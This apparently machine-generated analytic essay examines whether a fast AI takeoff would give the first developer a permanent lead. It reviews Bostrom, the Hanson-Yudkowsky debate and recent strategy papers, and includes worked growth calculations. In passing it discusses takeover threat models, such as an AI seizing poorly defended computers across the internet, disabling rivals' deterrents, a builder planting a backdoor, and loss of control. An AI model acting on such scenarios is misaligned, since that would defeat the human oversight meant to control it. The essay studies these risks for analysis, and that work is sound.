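# Fast AI takeoff and the promise of a permanent lead for whoever is first

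## What a takeoff is and what counts as a lead

An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. People who study it disagree about how long it would take, whether it would be smooth or come in a jump, and what the company or country that entered it first would gain. Some of them hold that AI able to improve AI would advance so quickly that whoever built it first would stay ahead for good. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the speed of takeoff as one of three main points on which forecasters disagree, along with whether present methods can reach human level at all and how quickly AI would then change the economy.

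### From Good to Bostrom

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In that passage, Good did not say how long the explosion would take. He also compared the machine only with humans, so the passage has no bearing on a second machine that a rival finishes some months later.

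According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider public in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, then took it up and thought that a takeoff might take days or even hours. His later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long technical treatment, begins from Good's paragraph. Most of the vocabulary now in use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

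Bostrom defined takeoff using a graph of the most capable AI system's ability over time. Takeoff begins when the system reaches the level of a typical adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. It ends at what he called strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present humanity. He treated the length of takeoff as separate from the time until it begins, so someone could think human-level AI is a century away and still expect takeoff to last a week.

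During a takeoff, a system may pass what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which its further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from the people around it. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrated in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, staff who spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching would save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement would come about 1.0005 times as fast. If Google also drove its employees to work, organised their thoughts and planned their meals, a 10 per cent gain in everything at once might make them nearly 10 per cent more productive, which would begin to speed up further improvement noticeably.

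In the AI version of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion, in the modern sense, is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating for some time. The loop can exist without an explosion, as it does with Google's search engine.

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. These categories differ in how people could respond. Over decades, governments could negotiate treaties, train new kinds of expert and try one policy after another. Over months or years, they could use existing institutions but would hardly have time to build new ones. Over hours, nobody would have time to deliberate, and the outcome would depend on earlier preparations.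 Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. Grace wrote out his argument step by step and did not think it held.

Other writers draw the boundaries differently. Pimpale calls a takeoff fast if it lasts hours to weeks and slow if it lasts months to years, so an eight-month takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Pimpale's. A less confusing convention is to call a takeoff fast if it lasts months or less, and to give the length whenever an author means something different. The takeoffs Bostrom calls fast, which last minutes to days, are then at the extreme end of the range.

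### Speed and shape

Takeoffs differ in continuity as well as duration. In a continuous takeoff, people already widely use slightly weaker systems by the time a stronger one appears. In a discontinuous takeoff, capability jumps suddenly, and nothing available shortly before the jump was nearly as useful. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that even a violent jump can follow a mathematically continuous function, so "continuous" here describes how a new system compares with the earlier trend. The system either does roughly what one would have predicted by extending recent progress, or it skips years of that progress at once.

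Small steps can add up quickly. In 2014 a technique called generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to generate images that another cannot distinguish from real ones, produced crude black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. Each group had made minor improvements on the last group's method and used more computing power, and no single project had leapt ahead.

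A takeoff can be fast or slow, and continuous or discontinuous. Suppose several companies release a new model every few weeks, each a little better than the last and each in use in offices and laboratories before its successor arrives, and the models climb from human level to far beyond it in eight months. That takeoff is continuous and fast. If the same climb took forty years, with gradual gains like those in rifles from decade to decade, it would be continuous and slow. Bostrom imagined a discontinuous and fast takeoff in which programmers lack one key insight for a long time. When somebody finds it, the system goes from below human level to radically above it without stopping at the stages between.

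A takeoff that is both discontinuous and slow is harder to picture, but Bostrom's discussion of whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a particular human brain in detail, suggests how one could happen. A half-finished emulation might be of little use, so the first one that worked would be a sudden jump to human level. If laws then restricted copying emulations and experimenting on them, and the easy improvements ran out, further progress could take decades. However, Bostrom expected improvement to come more easily just after the first success, and he raised the restrictions only as a possibility.

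Much of the dispute about takeoff comes from confusing its speed with its continuity. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a continuous takeoff, helped make "slow takeoff" the usual name for that view, but the takeoff he expects is slow only compared with a sudden jump. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects it to double within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, more than six times the present rate.

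In a post on the forum LessWrong titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon objected to calling a smooth takeoff "slow". Raemon argued that in a smooth takeoff each generation of AI helps develop the next, whereas in a sharp one AI contributes little to AI research until near the end, so smooth progress might take less calendar time. Raemon only weakly expects this, but even if it is wrong, the worry remains that policymakers who hear "slow" will assume they have longer to act, which the continuous view does not imply.

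The speed of a takeoff determines how long outsiders have to respond. Its shape affects whether anyone else has a comparable system when the leading one arrives, because if slightly weaker systems are already in use, rivals are likely to own some of them. An eight-month takeoff could leave governments almost no time to respond and still leave the leader with close competitors.

Progress may also start gradually and then speed up. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of working notes, describes a case in which AI improves gradually until it is a little below human level in general ability, then crosses some threshold and improves very quickly. The page quotes Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, who finds it extremely implausible that high-level AI would arrive before weaker AI that a well-resourced group could use to decisive strategic effect. On Drexler's view, any fast takeoff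 would begin in a world that AI had already changed a good deal. The notes suggest that some of the opponents have been describing different stages of the same process, with Christiano describing the years before the threshold and Yudkowsky what happens after it.

### Time leads, capability leads and permanent leads

A time lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. A capability lead is how much more capable the leader is at a given moment. If two laboratories build the same sequence of systems six months apart, the time lead stays at six months, but the capability lead depends on how fast the systems are improving. If six months of progress brings slightly better translation, few customers will notice which laboratory is ahead. If it takes a system from the level of a competent engineer to well beyond the best, the follower may have no product that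 can compete with the leader's.

A permanent lead is one that followers cannot close by any means open to them. Besides redoing the research, followers can read what the leader publishes, imitate its products, hire its staff, buy its technology and steal its secrets. The spread of advances by these routes is called diffusion. Theft of AI can be unusually complete, because a trained model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

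A lead can last a very long time without being permanent. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and its rulers executed anyone who revealed the technique or took silkworms abroad. Around AD 300, by Bostrom's account, a Japanese expedition captured silkworm eggs and four girls, and forced the girls to explain how to make silk. Byzantium was producing silk by 522.

The United States' lead with the atomic bomb was shorter, but while it lasted the Soviet Union had no bomb at all. The United States had the weapon in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, a lead of about 49 months by Bostrom's count. Soviet scientists closed the gap with the help of information from spies.

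### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the most extreme lead a project could hold a "decisive strategic advantage". A project has one if its superiority, in technology and otherwise, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A takeoff is a process that may or may not give any project this advantage. Several projects could go through a takeoff side by side without any of them becoming able to dominate the others.

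Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the owner's surroundings. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the owner may also have to be safe from present and future attacks.

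The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is a useful test of the definition because people still disagree about whether it was a decisive lead. Readers debated this in the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later instalment of her reading group. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities with the few weapons it had and quickly built more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The second reader has the better evidence, although the question can't be tested. Even when only one side has a weapon, its lead may not be decisive if the weapon is scarce and the opponent is large.

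An actor that can dominate its rivals may not be willing to. Senior American officers urged a preventive war in those years, Pimpale writes, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. Bostrom treated the ability to dominate and the decision to do so as separate questions. If the holder used its advantage to suppress all competitors, the result would be what he called a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. Under Pimpale's definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the power and a plausible political readiness to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own.

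Pimpale's version is narrower but shows the link to permanence more clearly, because it specifies the act that would turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Someone who held Bostrom's advantage but chose not to use it could lose it as soon as the followers caught up. Even a permanent lead in AI might not let a country dominate rivals whose nuclear weapons could survive a first strike and inflict unacceptable damage in return.

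In a comment on Grace's post, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to regard AI as different from other technologies. He and Bostrom disagreed more about how likely a sudden leap was than about its effects.

The first developer to cross an AI threshold will stay ahead permanently only if four conditions hold. First, AI must reach a point where its own research drives its improvement, and the gains must outweigh everything the rest of the world adds to its own systems. Second, the leader must pull away before the followers reach the same point, which depends on how many months behind they are and how much their slightly weaker systems can already do. Third, the leader must make new advances faster than its existing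 ones reach the followers through publication, hiring, purchase or theft. Finally, the leader must either keep improving faster than its rivals can, so that they never close the gap, or use the time it has to stop them by means they can neither resist nor deter.

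## The argument that the first across the threshold cannot be caught

Several writers have argued that a first developer would meet all these conditions, though most concentrated on one or two. Their combined argument has five premises. Some concern speed, others concern exclusivity (whether the gains stay with the project that made them), and one concerns the use of power.

1. AI reaches a threshold at which it can do AI research without human help (speed).
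2. Past that threshold, progress feeds on itself and accelerates (speed).
3. The process stays inside one project (exclusivity).
4. The gap between that project and its rivals therefore grows faster than they can close it (speed and exclusivity together).
5. The leader can use the gap to stop them (use of power).

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the resulting view the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, which sorts published statements by company heads, researchers and policy writers into three groups. The dominance group expects the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The "extinction" group expects humans to lose control of AI that far exceeds their abilities. The "replacement" group expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing military and economic order. The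 paper describes the dominance doctrine without endorsing it and notes that many experts hedge between the groups.

The fullest argument that a runaway would happen inside a single project is much older. Yudkowsky made it in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI very rapidly increasing its own ability.

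### The threshold

Yudkowsky placed the threshold at the point where an AI can do AI theory the way human researchers try to. He thought the AI would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, as well as its own code.

Below the threshold, self-improvement soon stops. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, can optimise its own code and run perhaps 50 per cent faster, but only once. Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could change some of its own rules for finding better rules. The new rules worked noticeably better and led to a few more changes, but then the improvements stopped. Yudkowsky concluded that people would have to improve an AI through their own research until it was good enough to take over that work.

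Yudkowsky's evidence that a threshold exists came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, by his figure, and their brains have similar gross anatomy, yet only humans developed science. A few final changes might therefore turn a mediocre general intelligence into a very powerful one. He called this only a light suggestion, and he was right to be cautious. The human line had millions of years to accumulate many separate adaptations, and a designed AI need not follow the path evolution took.

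*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a threshold that depends less on a breakthrough in theory. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They use "intelligence recursion" to mean AI research and development done without people, whereas in present research AI assists people. Yudkowsky mostly pictured one AI editing itself, while they picture a population of AIs designing the next generation.

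Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Its owner makes 10,000 copies. On paper that is the labour of a million researchers, but they consider a much smaller overall speed-up of ten times, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. That gap leaves ample room for delays, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The weak point of the illustration is its starting assumption that the first such AI exists, because once it does, copying it takes only more chips.

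### Progress that feeds on itself

In Yudkowsky's account of history, each stage improved the next while hardly changing itself. Natural selection improved brains at a rate he thought was steady or slightly accelerating. Human brains, roughly constant for the last ten thousand years, then improved knowledge and technology at a rate he thought was exponential or a little faster. An AI that redesigned its own mind would turn this chain into a loop, because better technology would then produce better minds.

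He explained the difference with a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so total earnings after *t* years are *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly return. An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds has a holding *y* that grows in proportion to its size, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so a starting holding of 1 compounds to *y* = e^(*mt*). Technology already grows in roughly the second way, while human brains stay the same. Yudkowsky argued that if the researchers improve as well, growth should be faster than exponential.

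He gave d*y*/d*t* = e^*y* as an extreme case, which he did not mean literally. If *y* starts at 0, the solution is *y* = −ln(1 − *t*), which reaches 0.7 at *t* = 0.5 and 2.3 at *t* = 0.9, and goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1.

The same loop could also fizzle out, as Eurisko's did. Yudkowsky expected it either to fizzle or to take off abruptly, because a smooth, moderate takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Under the right conditions, he noted, the neutron output of a mass of plutonium can double in a tenth of a second with *k* at only 1.0006.

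That comparison leaves out the time each generation takes. At a *k* of 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, which is quick only because each lasts less than a ten-thousandth of a second. If a round of AI improvement took a month, a doubling at the same *k* would take 96 years. A fast takeoff therefore requires short rounds or large gains per round, and a *k* just above 1 would not guarantee it.

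Yudkowsky had reasons to expect large gains. One was a sudden increase in computing power. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then seizes poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more machines legally. If ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would also run on the added hardware. Another was that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, so the first program able to think well on such hardware might also think very fast.

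Grace asked her reading group on Bostrom's book why intelligence should explode when investments, which also earn money that can earn more money, grow steadily. One reader answered that improving one's own mind would be a new field of investment, and that modern economic growth, though steady to people living through it, would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. That is a good reason to expect a new and higher rate of growth, but a weaker reason to expect growth to keep accelerating, as the premise requires.

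Shortages of computing power or energy are a further difficulty for the argument. According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance doctrine holds that AI might overcome them by designing faster and more efficient chips. But somebody must still manufacture the chips, and Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that commercial use of an advance in computing requires a new factory. He gave this as one reason a laboratory result showing a 50 per cent gain does not cause an international crisis.

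He declined to forecast how long a takeoff would take, but he said it would count against him if a self-modifying AI climbed from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stopped, or if programmers pushed an AI smoothly past that level to mildly superhuman ability without an explosion following. He conceded that it would also count against him to some degree if programmers carried an AI smoothly even to average human ability, which he thought possible but unlikely. Language models have followed that path for most of their history, since human researchers and larger training runs produced most of their gains. His account of the approach to the threshold has therefore done badly, although this does not settle what happens after it.

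### Why the gains would stay in one project

Fast growth in AI would not by itself give anyone a lasting lead. The computer industry also uses its products to improve its products, and no company or country took over the world with them. Yudkowsky argued that this was because nobody in that industry works alone. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, spent years building software tools that would help his team build better tools, but he still depended on other companies for chips and electricity and could not improve either. A project's gains compound only through the work it does itself, so one that buys most of its inputs grows at about the pace of its suppliers.

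An AI that does its own research would depend much less on outsiders for ideas. Yudkowsky expected it to have little to trade as well, because other AIs could not easily use its thoughts or its code. If two AIs of different design saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own internal concept of the apple and build further thoughts on it, so they would in effect think in different languages. They could build a common vocabulary from objects they had both seen, but even two copies of the same program would find this laborious. Improvements to their code would be just as hard to share, because a change that fits one design may be useless in another. An AI would find it far easier to change its own code than to adapt the change for a buyer.

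He supported this by pointing to how AI programmers worked in 2008. They could obtain raw data or a database of recorded chess games, but nobody bought ready-made knowledge to install in a new program, because it was easier to let each program learn everything again from examples. Only a few general algorithms spread widely.

The argument depends mostly on timing. Yudkowsky accepted that sufficiently sophisticated AIs could exchange insights and improvements. But he argued that an AI able to understand another's improvements and build them into a different design would already be able to do AI theory. The takeoff would then have started, and the first AI to reach that stage would have begun to pull away before any other AI was able to trade with it.

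Hanson replied that innovations leak and that progress usually comes from many contributors. Yudkowsky said that improvements would stay local unless the practice he described changed drastically, and much of it has since changed. Leading language models now share a broadly similar design, researchers publish many of their methods, and some developers let anyone download a trained model, the kind of ready-made knowledge that nobody could buy in 2008. A company might still keep its best methods secret, but the claim that rivals cannot catch it would then depend on secrecy and security, which can fail, rather than on a technical barrier.

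Yudkowsky's fallback argument was that even if AIs shared every advance with one another, people could not apply those advances to their own brains, which nobody designed to be upgraded. A whole economy of AIs might then take off together and leave humanity behind. This is a serious argument about what could happen to people, but the first project would have no advantage over the second in this scenario, since all the AIs advance together.

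### From a small head start to an insurmountable one

If gains are fast and stay in one place, even a small head start may be enough. Bostrom argued that a project that reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have enough time to deal with its competitors and establish a singleton. The argument depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the first project and the second. If the takeoff lasted a week, a rival one month behind would still be at the old level when the leader finished, as would a rival as far behind as the Soviet Union was in building the atomic bomb. If it lasted ten years, both rivals would start their own takeoffs long before the leader finished.

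Yudkowsky took the comparison further with a story about computer emulations of human brains. Several countries race to produce the first emulation that can do research, and one succeeds a day before the others. Computers by then are powerful enough to run its emulated researchers at ten thousand times human speed. In the first hour they do about a year's thinking and use it to make themselves ten times faster. In the second hour they do about ten years' thinking and reach a million times human speed, while their rivals' emulations are still having seizures and memory faults. Even a fifty-minute lead would give the researchers about a year of thought at the starting speed, enough to find more improvements before anybody else had the first one.

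He said he did not believe this scenario, which he had built to show that races become less stable as competitors do more of the work of improving themselves. If the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed because computers were still slow, he said, the winning team would probably gain no special advantage from being a day ahead. A sudden lead is also less likely when partial success is possible. In a race to build factories that can copy themselves, one country's machines might make 90 per cent of their own parts when another's make 50 per cent, so no single country would suddenly have the whole technology.

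The dominance doctrine drops most of these qualifications. In the version that Amadori and colleagues summarise, once AI does the research, the pace of progress depends solely on the abilities of the best AI systems. Any gap between the leader and the others could then only grow, and an actor that crossed the threshold with "even a small lead" could turn it into an "unsurmountable advantage". The word "solely" implies the premise about exclusivity. If followers can use the leader's published methods, products or stolen weights, their progress depends on the leader's abilities as well as their own.

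The claim is also ambiguous about which lead grows, since accelerating progress will widen the capability lead even if the time lead stays the same. For the advantage to be insurmountable, either the time lead must grow or the leader must use its superior systems to secure its advantage before the follower catches up.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a more modest and more defensible claim. They write that if automated research accelerated enough to produce superintelligence, the result could be a "strategic monopoly". Even without an intelligence explosion, it could advance capabilities fast enough to outpace rivals and possibly bring technological dominance. The advantage of moving first might then last for "years—or indefinitely". With their tenfold speed-up, if a rival needed six more months to automate its own research, the leader would in that time make progress that would have taken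 five years at the old pace. This is a reason to expect a large gap during those six months, but the passage gives no reason to think the advantage would last indefinitely rather than for years.

Company executives have made similar claims. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which the AI company Anthropic said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote more cautiously that a temporary lead could become a durable one. Amadori and colleagues also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* is about the rhetoric of an AI race. He listed the assumptions that the strong version of the scenario needs, including that AI can speed up AI research and that a lead can last indefinitely beyond some point. He nevertheless thought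 it plausible that AI would reach a phase in which the leader could keep its advantage permanently.

A common objection is that a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, answered that a superintelligence would do this after an intelligence explosion. Commenters on Grace's post discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a team 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. The largest AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so they would need a smaller increase.

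Grace added that, until the crossover, the outside world would probably be improving about as fast as the project, so the leader would begin its runaway improvement among competitors that had also been speeding up.

### Using the lead to stop rivals

A leader that only stayed ahead would still have to worry about imitation and theft. Under the last premise, the leader removes that worry by shutting down every rival programme. Yudkowsky defined a "winner-take-all" technology as one that tends to give some local group the *option* of becoming a singleton. He stressed that this was a claim about technology and implied nothing about whether the group would use the option, or use it cruelly. Hanson objected that a project that announced such a plan would in effect be declaring total war on everyone else.

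Yudkowsky also thought some kind of singleton was desirable. Without one, he expected powerful agents to waste vast resources defending themselves and racing to seize more, and he saw no way to prevent atrocities in places that nobody else controlled. A runaway AI was only one route to a singleton. If minds could not improve themselves quickly enough to take over, he would have favoured a constitutional order that its members controlled by majority vote.

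Hendrycks and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a lead in AI could become power over rival states. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways while their nuclear deterrent remained intact, for example with much better drones or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a strategic monopoly could also defeat the deterrent, for example if AI revealed the positions of submarines and mobile missile launchers, or made possible a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be more than a single new weapon, because it would speed up all later military research.

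Hendrycks and colleagues present these as possibilities, and their own paper gives a reason to doubt them. During the Cold War the United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete, but it could not build an impermeable defence. A much more capable research workforce might succeed, but it would still have to build, test and deploy the system while rivals watched. Yudkowsky made a similar point about self-replicating factories. A country that had them a week before anyone else would still have to design and debug weapons for them to make, and a week might be nowhere near enough.

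Hendrycks and colleagues compare a nation that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. The readers in Grace's group had argued over the same example years earlier. One pointed out that a few hundred men had overthrown an empire twice, under Cortés and Pizarro, without reinforcement from Europe. Others replied that the Spaniards had brought diseases to which they were immune, taken leaders hostage and gained many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too. The conquests show that a small force can exploit divisions among its opponents. They are much weaker evidence that superior technology alone is enough, as it would have to be against a united state with nuclear weapons.

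Christiano thought a leading AI project was more likely to have its assets taken than to steal enough from the rest of the world to avoid having to outproduce it. If a company became economically dominant, governments with armies could confiscate its assets. The leader would need military strength, or a government's protection, before its rivals understood how far ahead it was.

If the leader had that strength, then under the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, it would stop all other AI programmes by threat or attack and make its lead permanent. Some proponents hope instead that a coalition of democracies could stay ahead and use its position to press others into an agreement against the spread of the technology. They are not confident that the coalition would win, but they think democracies must attempt the race.

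### Where the forecast becomes a promise

So far the argument is a forecast of what an AI, or the project around it, would be able to do. People who describe being first as a prize also claim that the project's owners would be the ones to benefit. That claim needs a sixth premise, that the owners can control what they have built. Amadori and colleagues identify this premise as the central difference between the dominance and extinction doctrines, whose adherents largely agree about the pace and power of AI.

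Anyone who accepts the whole argument for a permanent lead has also accepted most of the argument for fearing the AI that would provide it, because the same premises make that AI harder to control. If progress accelerates past human pace, overseers have little time to notice that something is wrong. If only one project has the most capable system, no comparable system exists to check it. If the system can disable every rival's defences, it can probably disable its owner's as well.

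In 2008 Yudkowsky believed that a single project would probably pull far ahead of the rest, and that a runaway AI whose goals nobody had carefully designed would destroy everything people value. As Hanson summarised it, the only reasonable strategy for someone who could not prevent everyone else's attempts was to be first with an AI whose aims they really knew. Hanson accepted that conclusion but doubted the forecast behind it. On Yudkowsky's view, being first was worth something only to a project that had already solved the problem of control, and the benefit was supposed to go to humanity.

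Yudkowsky has since become still more pessimistic about the race. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, answers that it does not matter who wins, because everyone would die: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." Yudkowsky is the person most closely associated with the idea of a runaway AI, but he rejects the promise of a permanent lead that others have drawn from it.

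Hendrycks and colleagues write that a full-throttle intelligence recursion might bring a strategic monopoly, but that losing control would be "highly likely and the default". They warn that the prospect of a monopoly would tempt states to take bigger risks, and that officials who feared defeat might accept a chance of catastrophe above ten per cent. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test, before which scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit of acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from seeking the monopoly.

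Others describe what the winner gains without mentioning the sixth premise. As *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out, advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's phrase. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, promises a "decisive economic and military advantage" in *The Free World Must Prevail*. Both men have written about the problem of control elsewhere, but anyone who hears only the conclusion won't learn that the winner's advantage depends on control.

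Even if the AI obeyed its operators, the country that won the race might not gain the permanent lead. Amadori and colleagues point out that whoever controlled a superintelligent system inside the winning state could subvert its political and military authorities. An engineer might build in a backdoor, or a small group of officials or executives might keep the system for themselves. Democracies would be especially vulnerable because they depend on nobody being strong enough to ignore the checks on power. The lead would then belong to a faction, and citizens who had supported the race to protect their form of government would have lost that form of government.

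The number of premises also matters. If each of the five had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the whole case would have about a 33 per cent chance. Adding control as a sixth premise, also at 80 per cent, would reduce that to 26 per cent. The premises are not really independent, because a very fast takeoff would leave less time for leaks and for rivals to respond. Confidence about speed should therefore raise confidence about the rest, although it should lower confidence about control.

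## A worked example of what growth does to a head start

According to the dominance doctrine, once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. A simple calculation shows when this is true, and for which kind of lead. Suppose two developers improve along the same path, one six months behind the other. They own the same number of chips, and neither copies or obstructs the other. The time lead is therefore always six months, but the capability lead depends on the kind of growth. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

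### Steady growth, accelerating growth and a ceiling

If capability doubles every four months, a six-month lead is one and a half doublings, so the leader is always 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as the follower. When the follower is at level 1, the leader is at 2.8. A year later they are at 8 and 22.6. The difference between them has grown from 1.8 to 14.6, but the ratio is the same.

For accelerating growth, suppose the leader's capability is *C*/(*T* − *t*), where *C* is a constant, *T* is the date at which the formula runs to infinity, and *T* − *t* is the number of months left. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The follower's formula runs to infinity six months later, so the leader is (*T* − *t* + 6)/(*T* − *t*) times as capable. With *C* set at 12, so that the leader is at level 1 a year before *T*, the two develop like this:

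| Months before *T* | Leader's level | Follower's level | Ratio | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 months |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 | 1.71 | 7 | 6 months |
| 0.25 | 48 | 1.92 | 25 | 6 months |

For most of the year, the accelerating leader is less far ahead than the steady leader. Its ratio to the follower passes 2.8 only about three months before *T*, then rises very quickly. The follower still reaches each level, including 48, six months after the leader.

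Now suppose that capability has a ceiling of 48 for both developers. When the leader reaches it, the leader is 25 times as capable as the follower. That ratio falls to 13 after three months, 5 after five months and 1 after six months. The follower closes most of the gap at the end because its growth is fastest then. Counting the approach to the ceiling, the leader is at least ten times as capable as the follower for about four months.

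Acceleration therefore widens the capability lead without lengthening the time lead. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The example supports the claim that the gap would widen, but whether a winner-take-all outcome becomes more likely depends on what the leader does during the months when the gap is wide.

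The ratios also depend on how one measures capability. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so those odds have grown exponentially. "Twenty-five times as capable" therefore means little without a unit, but a delay of six months is the same on either scale.

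### How short a round of improvement can get

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability literally to become infinite. The formula is useful if it fits part of the growth, but something must interrupt that growth before *T*. He argues that the most likely cause is the generation time, the length of one round of improvement.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the conditions for an uninterrupted loop. If the researchers are AIs running on the chips they improve, each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least some minimum time, capability never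 becomes infinite, even with enormous gains per round.

Such a minimum is very plausible. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months and building a new chip factory takes years. Adjusting a model after training is much faster, and redesigning the software around it can take seconds, but Ord expects improvements of that kind to run out soon if nothing else changes.

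A constant six-month lead produces a larger capability gap when rounds are shorter. If each round doubles capability and takes three months, the leader is two rounds ahead and four times as capable as the follower. With one-month rounds the leader is six rounds ahead and 64 times as capable, and with one-week rounds it is 26 rounds ahead and about 67 million times as capable.

Ord sketches a takeoff in which growth starts at the pace human researchers can manage, then speeds up as AI takes over and the rounds shorten. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate, and finally it levels off. In such a takeoff, the ratio between the two developers would start at 2.8 and climb. It would hold steady at 64 if doublings settled at one a month, then fall back to 1 as both developers approached the limit.

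How long the ratio stayed high would depend on how far away the limit was. Davidson and colleagues estimate, with large uncertainty, that better software alone might multiply "effective compute", a measure that combines the amount of computing with how efficiently software uses it, by about a trillion, or about 40 doublings. At one doubling a month, this would take more than three years, and the leader would be 64 times ahead for most of that time. At one a day, which Davidson and colleagues regard as conceivable but far from certain, the leader would finish in under six weeks, more than four months before the follower began.

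### What would make the lead last

In the second case, the leader would have months in which nobody else had anything comparable. It could use them to block the follower through the threats or attacks that the dominance doctrine describes. In the earlier example with a ceiling at level 48, it would have only about four months to do so, and its advantage would be shrinking for most of that time.

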